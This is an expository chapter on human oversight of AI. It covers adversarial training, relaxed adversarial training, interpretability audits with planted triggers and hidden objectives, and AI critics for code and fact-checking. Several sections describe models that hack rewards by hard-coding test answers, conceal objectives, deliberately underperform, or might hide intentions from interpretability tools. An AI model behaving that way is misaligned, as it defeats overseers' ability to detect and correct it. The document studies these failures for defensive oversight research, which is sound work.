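Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped to make failures on ordinary text far rarer, and had made only limited gains against the kinds of attack it trained on. He also thought the definition of injury was too broad. He would have preferred to count only a narrow set of clear failures as catastrophes and train the classifier on a wider set, leaving a safety margin between the two.

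The team later said publicly that its first announcement had been too positive. Its follow-up tests suggested that the classifier had learned little from the adversarial examples. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it still accepted over 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites, although labellers had called two-thirds of them injurious. The model was small and had only about 6,000 human-written adversarial examples to learn from. The team also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the odd style of text written with the tool, which would make it more likely to reject such text but no better at recognising injuries.

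Some critics thought a doubling was too small to count as robustness. One had hoped for a classifier that nobody could break without help, and thought that finding a failure was still about as hard for a person as before. A member of the team replied that the project had made more progress on attack than on defence, and that a larger model would learn more from each example. Others questioned the choice of problem, arguing that letting attackers write any text had made the task unusually hard, and that more reading or advice from specialists might have shown this earlier. Defenders of the project thought its ambition was about right.

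The critics are more convincing about the classifier itself, because a system that accepts an explicit death after an hour's work is not reliable by any demanding standard. The experiment provides better support for the tool, which saved time in both comparisons. Contractors also found the work much more frustrating without it. The team later had the impression that the tool helped even more with severe failures, which took several rounds of word replacement, but did not measure this.

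Retraining the classifier more often would have been an easy improvement. Redwood updated it only once during the tool-assisted round, so a contractor who found a trick could keep using it. Frequent retraining would have made each trick stop working sooner and pushed contractors to look for new ones.

### Describing a situation instead of writing an input

Some failures depend on inputs that nobody can produce during training. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who proposed Redwood's project, imagined a model that behaves well unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody is known to have factored. Someone may publish the factors one day, and the model could then recognise them by multiplying them together.

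Christiano's solution was relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary only has to describe a situation, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048", rather than construct an example of it. The overseer must then judge whether the model would behave unacceptably in that situation. Unacceptable behavior here includes deceiving the overseer, but not making an honest mistake or failing to do anything useful.

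Hubinger, in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, turned this idea into a quantity that training can reduce:

penalty = P(the situation arises in use) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given the situation)

If the overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that the factors will occur and a 90% chance that the model would then misbehave, the penalty is the product, 0.9%. Including the first probability keeps training from focusing on situations that will never happen.

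Clean test results can't replace a search for failures, even when failures are random. Hubinger supposes that a model has behaved acceptably for n training steps and that, before testing, every failure rate seemed equally likely. The chance of at least one unacceptable act in the next m steps is then m/(m + n + 1). After a million clean steps, that chance is almost one half over the next million steps and about 1% over the next 10,000. Like the 3/n limit on a clean record, this calculation assumes that training and use look alike. That assumption fails for a model that misbehaves only when it meets a particular trigger.

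#### Whether proposing or checking is harder

Christiano saw the adversary as the main difficulty. In his illustration, each new failure takes twice as long to find as the one before, so doubling the length of a search yields only one more. Other failures still appear when the model is in use, because it then meets far more inputs than any tester tries. He hoped that descriptions of inputs would make the search easier, and he wanted to limit them so that an adversary could propose "an input that contains X" but not "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone".

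Hubinger dropped that limit, so an adversary in his version may propose "an input on which the model behaves unacceptably". This description is trivial to write and covers every possible failure, but the overseer still has to estimate how likely such an input is, which was the original question. He accepts that either the adversary must put useful detail into the description or the overseer must discover it.

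The two views are more similar than they seem, because a good adversary makes checking easier by being specific, which requires knowledge of the model. The version that puts more weight on checking is less promising for human overseers, because they have to answer a question about the model's behaviour in general instead of looking for a particular thing.

#### What the overseer would have to know

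Redwood's labellers read a sentence and decided whether someone got hurt. In relaxed adversarial training, the overseer may have no sentence to read, because nobody has produced the input, and must predict the model's response from an understanding of the model. Hubinger thinks this would require tools that show what the model has learned about the world, which factors most affect its decisions, what it would do in situations nobody can set up, and what goal it is pursuing, if it has one. The overseer also needs a reasonable idea of the situations in which people will use the model.

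Rejecting a model is easier than approving one. An overseer who starts out uncertain needs only a plausible account of how the model might go wrong to reject it, but must be very confident that no such account is true to approve it. Approval is therefore possible only if some model performs well and is transparent enough for the overseer to verify. Hubinger considers this the most demanding condition. If no sufficiently transparent model can do useful work, a careful overseer will reject every model.

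In his scheme, a person checks the model with that model's own help, so a model that has already gone wrong could mislead the person. One remedy is to get help from an earlier version that people still trust. When an inspection finds a problem, the overseer can search saved versions to find when it appeared and restart training from just before then.

Readers also objected that training a model to reduce an overseer's suspicion may teach it to look acceptable instead of being acceptable. Hubinger replied that the method only has to work before a model becomes deceptive. Until then, the danger is that training will exploit accidental errors in the overseer's judgement, which he thought developers could manage. The overseer would therefore have to begin these checks before there was any sign of deception, and could not easily tell if they had begun too late.

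### When AI does the searching

Redwood also tried to replace its human attackers with a language model. The team trained two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded the language model for writing snippets on which they disagreed. Many of the disagreements were false alarms by one classifier rather than injuries the other had missed, and the language model kept producing similar text. Ziegler and colleagues thought the approach also had a deeper problem, because if the attacking model could recognise injuries better than the classifier, the team would have done better to use it as the classifier.

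Filan objected that an automated attacker could still be useful without knowing the right answers, by pointing people to the examples where their labels would teach the classifier most. Ziegler agreed that the team had overstated its argument, but he still doubted that an attacker built from the same model as the classifier, with no extra data, could reliably produce real failures.

In the paraphrase round, GPT-3 wrote the variations, the classifier discarded those it already recognised as injurious, and people labelled the rest. Only 21% of the training examples from this round contained an injury, but that was still about 2,600, compared with about 700 from the manual round. People can label a snippet much faster than they can write one, so each hour of their work produced more examples. But GPT-3 was rewording failures that people had already found, which is more likely to add examples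 of known kinds of failure than to reveal new ones.

By 2025, AI agents had taken over more of the search. The Claude-based agent that Anthropic used to assess OpenAI's models invented situations and tried them on the target model, as Redwood's contractors had done by hand. A person working with such an agent no longer needs the patience to try many wordings or a feel for which change will lower a score, and fluent writing matters less.

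People still have to decide what counts as a failure, and Redwood's experience suggests that this is hard. Its staff wrote a detailed definition and tested the labellers on it, but borderline cases still made the results difficult to interpret. An agent that generates failures on demand will find the cases a loose definition doesn't settle much faster than contractors did. People also have to judge whether a simulated situation is realistic, since a model may behave oddly because the scenario makes no sense, or behave well because it recognises a test.

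Humans also still have to judge how severe each failure is. A hundred mild failures may matter less than one explicit death, and an agent rewarded for the number of failures it finds has the same incentive as Redwood's contractors to collect mild ones. Reviewers need to notice when fifty reports describe the same weakness in different words, and when a type of situation is missing. Noticing what is missing is the skill closest to the researcher's in Redwood's experiment, since reviewers have to think of ways the model might fail independently of the agent's list.

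Reading 10,000 agent transcripts at three minutes each would take 500 hours, so in practice another AI has to rank or summarise them, and it can hide some failures from reviewers. If the ranking puts 60% of the real failures in front of reviewers and they recognise 80% of those, they catch 48% of the total. Reviewers who look only at the top of the list cannot tell that there are more failures further down.

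Using one model as both searcher and summariser, as Anthropic did, could make this worse. If Claude does not classify some behaviour as a problem, a Claude-based agent may not look for it and a Claude-written summary may not mention it. Reading a random sample of the full transcripts would catch some omissions from the summaries, but not the situations the agent never tried. To find those, an organisation needs some people who still search for themselves, so it has a reason to keep tools like Redwood's even when an agent can produce far more test inputs.

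## Reading interpretability outputs

A search for failures can show that a model goes wrong on a particular input but not why, so the overseer has little idea which other inputs would cause the same failure. Interpretability outputs are meant to help the overseer find the cause, but they are evidence that people can misread.

### What the overseer sees

To produce an output, a model turns its input into long lists of numbers called activations. People can't read these directly, so interpretability tools present information about them in forms that people can look at, usually one of four.

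A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most affected the output, as the highlighting in Redwood's tool did. It helps only if the overseer already has an input that shows the problem. Feature synthesis works without one, because the overseer picks an output, such as the label "bullfrog", and the tool constructs images that push the classifier towards it. People often find these images hard to describe.

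Named features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation into a few components from a learned dictionary. A person or another AI looks at the examples that activate each component most, then names the component. A feature named "true statement" might respond to whatever educated people believe, and the examples might not reveal the difference.

The newest form of interpretability output is a written description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses two copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and describes it in English. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt activation is close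 to the original. This reward doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. The team kept it readable by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far.

### From output to verdict

An overseer gets from any of these outputs to a verdict by forming a hypothesis about the cause, predicting what the model would do if the hypothesis were right, and testing the prediction. Anthropic followed these steps in 2026, when early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages.

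In one case the prompt mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. The written descriptions already referred to Russian at words before "vodka". This suggested the hypothesis that the model had picked up misleading cues and was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, rather than the obvious guess that the word "vodka" had triggered the Russian answer.

Removing "vodka" should bring back an English answer if the word caused the Russian one, but should make no difference if the model had already inferred that the user was a Russian speaker. The team replaced "vodka" with "champagne" and the model still answered in Russian.

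This ruled out "vodka" as the whole explanation but didn't show what caused the behavior. Training may have taught the model to answer English prompts in other languages, so the team checked the training data. They found examples with prompts translated into English and answers still in the original language. An overseer who knows this can repair the data, a step that would have been hard to justify from the descriptions alone.

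The team may not have needed the tool to think of the cause. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, described the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. One model included faulty training data in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and the other in six of ten. Three other cases from the same work gave similar results. If plausible causes are that easy to list, a tool is more useful for choosing between them than for suggesting them.

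### Planted triggers in image classifiers

Researchers must already know the right answer to measure how well people read these outputs, so most studies plant a fault in the model. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 faults in a standard image classifier by training it on altered data. The classifier then tended to label pictures with a smiley-face sticker as bullfrogs and photographs containing a fork as cicadas. Four of the faults were triggered by stickers, four by everyday objects, and four by visual styles such as wood grain.

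The researchers first tried 16 saliency tools on images that contained a sticker, and compared the area each tool highlighted with the sticker's position. Most of the tools struggled to beat an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using the classifier. A saliency map can therefore look sensible because it traces the objects in an image, yet reveal little about the model.

They then tested nine feature synthesis methods on 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from one method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. For each fault, participants picked the trigger from eight options. With the best method, they were right about 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise a trigger, they recognised about 42% of the triggers. Combining the methods seemed to help slightly, but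 the difference was not statistically significant. No method helped people find the styles.

An overseer looking for an unknown fault has no list of eight options that includes the right answer. Casper and colleagues add that planting a trigger tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the response, so real faults may be harder to find. However, the participants were members of the public with no training in reading such images, and specialists might do better.

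A competition the following year gave some support to that last possibility. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one entry beat the 49% record. The organisers also challenged entrants to identify four secret object triggers by any means, without a list of options. The five entries got 15 of their 20 guesses right, and two found all four triggers.

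The task was hard because entrants had to separate the planted links from ordinary ones. In one case, a potted plant made the classifier label an image "punching bag", but an entrant guessed that the trigger was boxing gloves, which ordinarily go with punching bags. Both entries that found every trigger compared the altered classifier with an unaltered one, so that ordinary links would cancel out. An overseer looking for a fault that arose in normal training may have no unaltered model for comparison.

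### Audits of language models

A language model can hide a fault in far more ways than an image classifier can. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw, and teams who don't know what the flaw is try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams found the hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit its reward, scoring well without doing what its developers wanted, and further training had taught it to conceal this.

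Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging because they had to come up with the objective themselves. But with only four teams, the result is consistent with a true success rate from about 30% to 95%, by the Wilson formula. The game is also hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer cannot play again.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator in place of people. They gave it 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The team trained half of the models on documents describing the behaviour and half on example conversations. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

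The investigator, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

| Help given to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the model must continue an answer from given opening words | 51.6% |
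| Summaries from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering: the tool alters activations to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, and they did better than chat only when a second AI wrote varied prompts for them. Five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training, white-box tools lowered the rate by about four percentage points.

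Investigations sometimes failed even when a tool found the right clue. One model cheated on coding problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder turned up features about the format of programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general coding questions and missed the cheating. Tools could also distract the investigator, which questioned the model about a third as often when it had summaries from another agent as when it had chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a second AI, the investigator never used the tool.

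These success rates are weak evidence of how often people would succeed. A programmer might have recognised at once what the competition features meant, and Sheshadri and colleagues think better agents may also close the gap. A person would probably cope less well than an AI with the volume of output. The sparse autoencoder tool drew up to 50 features from each word or word fragment across 50 prompts, and the team had to filter these heavily before even an AI could use them.

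Black-box tools are also unlikely to keep their lead in every setting. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another 2025 game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. The more general lesson for human oversight is to compare whole investigations with and without a tool, because readers may not use a clue that appears in its output.

### Explanations that predict behaviour

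Karvonen and colleagues ran this kind of comparison in August 2026 on faults that nobody had planted. In one example, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, explained a short function called randomNum, which picks a random whole number from 0 to one less than "max" and then adds "min". With a max of 10 and a min of 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9.

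One hypothesis is that the names misled Gemma into reading "max" as an upper limit. If so, renaming the two numbers "a" and "b" should prevent the error. Renaming them reduced the number of wrong answers from 26 of 30 to 1.

An AI investigator collected thousands of odd behaviours like this, mostly from real users' prompts, and tested edits to the prompts. Another AI, the reader, then saw a transcript and a proposed edit and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some readers could also consult an interpretability tool. The table shows the chance that a reader rated a randomly chosen correct claim as more likely than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

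| Evidence available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 81.4% | 81.9% | 79.3% |
| With answers to questions about activations | 81.0% | 81.0% | 78.4% |
| With written descriptions of activations | 80.8% | 81.2% | 65.4% |
| With named features | 81.2% | 80.9% | 74.6% |

No tool improved on the transcript, although the readers used what the tools gave them. With the written descriptions, Opus 4.8 predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a shift in threshold than a gain in sensitivity.

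The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but they explicitly said that one caused the other for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour. In one misleading case, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions listed famous streamers, so the reader concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that the default didn't matter. With the transcript alone, the reader had noticed that "xqc" appeared nowhere else.

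The descriptions could also help the reader predict Gemma's behavior. When recommending a model for a chatbot, Gemma once chose one that cannot generate text. The descriptions did not mention the difference between models that generate text and models that do not, so the reader correctly predicted that reminding Gemma what a chatbot does would not change its recommendation.

Since all the readers were AIs, the study doesn't measure how well people would do. But Gemini's score fell by 14 percentage points with the written descriptions while the other two scores hardly changed, so the effect of this evidence depends heavily on the reader.

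### Text that looks like an explanation

Written descriptions are attractive because anyone can read them, whereas the outputs of earlier tools are complex and need interpreting, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges. But the descriptions contain false details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust the general theme more than the specifics, and to give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring words.

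The researchers also tested one description by editing it. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, and the description suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and pushed the model in the direction of the difference between them. This changed the rhyme about half the time. The activations described evidently had some influence on the poem, but they did not contain the whole plan.

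A more serious worry is that the training reward encourages descriptions that distinguish an activation from others without explaining what it represents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an earlier system by Chalnev whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as evidence that the training process worked, not that the descriptions were good. Much simpler tools did better at classifying the same activations.

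This matters for one of the method's most sensitive uses, detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of such suspicion more often in test transcripts than in real use, and less often after they made the tests more realistic. They concluded that the method can detect unspoken suspicion. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts only that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. A state that responded to stilted writing would produce the same pattern, so an overseer should be careful about calling the state a belief.

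More training does not reliably improve descriptions of a model's activations. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested descriptions on auditing tasks such as noticing that a hint had misled a model. Scores improved early in training, but some later fell. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, slowed the growth of false claims and bad writing during training by having descriptions capture a range of possible activations instead of a single one.

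Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read this text without any special tool. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in such reasoning affect later ones. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. Eighty people with university degrees then tried to pick the influential sentence from four options.

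Participants correctly identified which earlier sentence had affected a later one in a model's reasoning 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Education and experience with AI made no difference. Even on questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most popular answer was right only about 40% of the time. In one example, the model wrote that each sprint was 60 metres. Deleting an earlier sentence that gave exactly that figure changed nothing, but a remark about breaking the problem down step by step did affect what the model wrote.

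This result is narrow. The problems were simple sums that the models always solved, and a sentence could count as influential because it changed the order of the work without affecting the answer. The experiment did not test whether people would notice a model writing down a plan to cheat, but it does suggest that overseers should not trust their sense of how one step led to another. Karvonen and colleagues add that, in their study of models that reason in writing, the causes of many behaviours were hard to predict from the reasoning, and some of the reasoning misrepresented the cause.

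### Planted and natural faults

Tools that helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours did not help with the natural ones that Karvonen and colleagues studied. They suggest that a planted behaviour often leaves something in the activations that doesn't belong in the conversation. For example, if a developer trains a model to hint at the word "moon" but never say it, an overseer can look at which concepts are active as the model begins its answer and flag any that the prompt does not contain. The names "max" and "min", by contrast, were in Gemma's prompt, and the difficulty was recognising that they had caused the error.

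*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured how often this kind of clue appears. In 12 models with a secret word, written descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text. At the lower rate, ten independent descriptions would name it at least once about 78% of the time. Because the model never says the word, this partly answers the objection that such descriptions only reword the text the model is processing. But a tool could still guess the word from good enough hints.

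The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. In AuditBench, average success across tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest, though every group had the same 14 behaviours. Text completion reached 86.6% on the easiest group, which was trained on documents, probably because it prompts a model to produce text like its training data. Tests on planted behaviours may therefore overstate how well both black-box and white-box tools work.

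Planted faults are a good substitute for deliberate sabotage, since an attacker could alter the training data just as Casper and colleagues did. For accidental faults, success on planted ones is better treated as an upper estimate. The everyday objects are the most realistic of the 12 image triggers. They fooled the classifier in only 31% to 43% of cases, compared with at least 82% for stickers and styles. Yet people eventually found all the objects and none of the styles, so triggers that fool the classifier less often are not always harder to find.

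Karvonen and colleagues' test on natural behaviours included only behaviours that appeared in at least 30% of responses, and only causes that someone could check by editing a prompt. An overseer who can check a cause that way doesn't need an interpretability tool. The tools are most valuable when editing the prompt wouldn't settle the question, such as when a model may have an unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. Because the tools failed on the easier cases, they may also fail on these harder ones, though the test didn't show that they do.

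### Whether a tool can become a crutch

None of the models in these studies tried to outwit the tool. One critic of interpretability argued that giving an overseer a tool could make it easier for a model to deceive them. The overseer sees only the tool's description of the model, and any description short enough to be useful leaves something out. A model that understood the tool could hide its intentions in what the description omits.

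The critic imagined a network that recognises cars and plans to misbehave only at night. The network must check somewhere whether it is dark, but a tool might omit that check from its output as a routine adjustment for poor light. Any overseer, however intelligent, would then approve the network. A tool that could identify why the check mattered could report that the network was deceptive, leaving the overseer with nothing to do. The critic therefore called such tools a crutch, and preferred to train a detector directly to recognise deception.

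Hubinger replied that the tools only have to work before a model becomes deceptive, which was also his answer to critics of relaxed adversarial training. In his view, it is already too late if someone has to judge an arbitrary finished model. He thought a model would have to lose its myopia and begin choosing outputs for their consequences before it could deceive, so an overseer could watch for that earlier change.

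The critic still thought that inspecting finished models could work, unless the model was much more intelligent than the overseer. Another participant pointed out a serious gap in this alternative by asking what data a deception detector would learn from and why it would then work on real models. The critic also admitted that nobody can train a human overseer in this way, so people will need some kind of tool. The objection still gives them a good reason to ask what that tool leaves out.

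AuditBench contains a mild version of the problem. The researchers collected both prompts and forced opening words that made their models confess, then trained the models not to. On the hardest models, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone. White-box tools stopped helping too, although the researchers had not trained the models against them. Hubinger's plan carries a similar risk, which developers could reduce by keeping some tools out of training and using them only for checks.

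### The skills that white-box evidence requires

There is little direct evidence about who reads interpretability outputs well. Some studies measure only whether users like a tool. For example, *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), which presents an interface for exploring language models, acknowledges that its user study relied on subjective ratings and short sessions. No experiment described here compared trained specialists with beginners on the same outputs, so the necessary skills have to be inferred from the mistakes readers make.

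Overseers need to know how a tool produces its output. For example, some tools describe an activation in words and are trained to write descriptions that help rebuild it. An overseer who knows this won't be surprised when a description includes an invented detail, such as a king, and will look for repeated themes instead. Saliency maps can also look like the output of an edge detector, and an overseer who has seen this will want to compare the two before trusting a map.

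Reading these outputs also takes knowledge of the subject. The features about programming competitions were useful only to a reader who knew how a program might cheat on its tests. To recognise that boxing gloves were a poor guess, a reader had to ask what a classifier would normally associate with a punching bag. An interpretability specialist may therefore need to work with someone who knows the field where the model is used.

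Designing a fair test is the skill that comes up most often. A good edit changes only one thing, which is hard to achieve. Even with a capable AI running the experiments, Karvonen and colleagues discarded about a tenth of the claims because the edit had changed more than one thing, and another tenth because the result didn't replicate. The overseer should also write down a prediction before looking at the result, or almost any outcome can seem to fit the hypothesis.

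Finally, overseers need to be able to disregard a tool's output. The reader that misjudged the Twitch example had the right answer until it saw the list of streamers. If overseers read the transcript and recorded a verdict before opening the tool, they would at least know when its output had changed their minds, and could then check whether it was a good reason to do so.

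## Reviewing outputs with AI critics and AI-gathered evidence

Most reviewers see only a model's output, not its internal workings. They usually get help from an AI critic, which points out flaws in the output, or from an AI that gathers evidence and leaves the verdict to the reviewer. A critic saves the reviewer more work, but its comments are already judgements, so a reviewer who accepts them too easily will repeat its mistakes.

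### OpenAI's code critic

In 2024, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find faults in code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT quotes parts of an answer and comments on what is wrong with each. In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function meant to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". The function only checked that the file's location began with those characters, and CriticGPT pointed out that an attacker could bypass the check with a similarly named folder.

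McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) needed code with known bugs to train and test the critic in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. They also asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably harder to find. A second test set contained bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. These were more natural but easier to spot and less serious, since an earlier rater had already caught them.

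The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, the language of the code under review, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code and consult manuals. Even so, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did.

McAleese and colleagues thought the main reason was that contractors made fewer comments. Some contractors also lacked specialist knowledge, such as familiarity with a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were hard. The researchers believed that other people could have done better than the critics, but these contractors were typical of the people whose judgements trained ChatGPT.

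Contractors also compared reviews of the same code without knowing who wrote them. They preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones over 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but 63% of the time on naturally occurring ones. CriticGPT had trained mostly on inserted bugs, so the lower figure is a better guide to how it would do in ordinary use.

### People as a filter for the critic

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. The more comments it made, the more likely it was to report a real bug, but also an invented one. OpenAI could adjust how many comments the critic made, which involves the same trade-off as moving an overseer's threshold.

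Contractors who worked with CriticGPT started from its comments and edited them. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. Their reviews were more thorough than those of unaided contractors and about as thorough as the critic's, but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the critic's. No setting of the critic alone matched the team on both thoroughness and avoiding such errors. In signal detection terms, the contractors improved sensitivity, mostly by removing false alarms rather than by finding bugs the critic had missed.

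This did not make the team's reviews clearly better overall. On natural bugs, contractors preferred the team's reviews to unaided human ones 60.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% for CriticGPT alone, and the margins of error overlap. Adding a person to the critic is therefore worthwhile mainly where invented bugs cause serious problems.

A more thorough review also does not guarantee a correct verdict. To test verdicts directly, the researchers gave contractors pairs of solutions to programming competition problems. Only one solution in each pair worked, and contractors had 20 minutes to identify it without running the code. They found this hard to do alone, and critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve such hard problems, while the critic had only one attempt at each critique and failed to spot the bugs.

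A further test covered ChatGPT answers that one contractor had already rated flawless, most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave such a low rating to only 6% of the answers first rated flawless. Part of the difference probably arose because CriticGPT picked out weaker answers, but some contractors may also have accepted objections that were wrong. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that contractors sometimes mislabelled answers after reading about invented problems.

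### The reviewer that OpenAI put into use

OpenAI later judged CriticGPT unsuitable for practical use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that can search a whole code base and run code while it reviews a proposed change. These abilities helped it find more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. By October 2025, it was reviewing over 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI.

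The team deliberately let the reviewer miss somewhat more bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. By its reasoning, a comment is worth showing if this quantity is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would take an hour to deal with later, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment is then worth showing if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If catching the bug would save only five minutes, showing the comment saves no time overall, even if it is certain to be right.

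Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite balance for automated checks during training, where a developer can accept more false alarms to catch more mistakes because no one has to read the checks one by one.

Developers changed their code after about 53% of the reviewer's comments, and after 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by OpenAI's own coding agent. These rates suggest that the comments were worth reading, although developers may sometimes follow bad advice. The rates don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. The team warns that developers might treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety, which is a particular risk here because the tool's makers tuned it to withhold uncertain comments.

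### Sending doubtful cases to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Google DeepMind researchers measured verdicts directly, using 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The task was to judge whether each sentence was accurate. Three specially trained raters checked every sentence, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

The AI fact-checker, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, broke a sentence into separate claims and searched the web for evidence on each. It then picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the majority verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence. If 33 runs remained and 20 agreed, its confidence was 61%.

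The human raters came from Prolific, an online service that recruits people for studies. The researchers screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts.

| Who gives the verdict | Right on the 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One unaided person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several unaided people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided people judging its low-confidence cases | 89.3% |
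| AI, with people who see its evidence judging those cases | 91.3% |

Majority voting helped, but less than it would have if the raters' mistakes had been independent. The majority of five independent raters who are each right 75% of the time would be right about 90% of the time. The study's appendix gives the majority vote's accuracy as 84.7% instead of 80.6%, but both figures are below the AI's.

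Unaided people could still improve on the AI because they were better at the cases it found hard. Its confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences. On these, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. On the other 1,638 sentences, the AI was right about 92% of the time. The formula from the hospital audits, which weights each part by its share of the cases, gives the accuracy of the whole arrangement:

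0.854 × 92.4% + 0.146 × 71.3% ≈ 89.3%

People therefore corrected about 30 more sentences than they spoiled. This modest gain may be an overestimate, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result. About 125 mistakes also remained among the sentences that the AI had kept. These confident mistakes made up more than half of the remaining errors, and helping the reviewers could not have removed them because no person would see them.

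### What to show the reviewer

The researchers next tried to make people more accurate on the 280 difficult sentences. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's work: its search results, the quotations it had selected as evidence, its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. One of these groups saw the AI argue for both verdicts, as in a short debate.

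Search results together with quoted evidence were the only form of help that made raters significantly more accurate than the unaided group. Raters who saw both were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for unaided raters. One chart caption gives the unaided figure as 69.3%, which would reduce the gain from six percentage points to four.

An average like this combines how reviewers do when their assistant is right with how they do when it is wrong. If p is the assistant's own accuracy, then

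accuracy = p × (accuracy when the assistant is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when the assistant is wrong)

Raters with the evidence were right on 79.3% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly and 64.0% of those it had judged wrongly. Since the AI was right 60.5% of the time, the formula gives an overall accuracy of 0.605 × 79.3% + 0.395 × 64.0% ≈ 73.3%.

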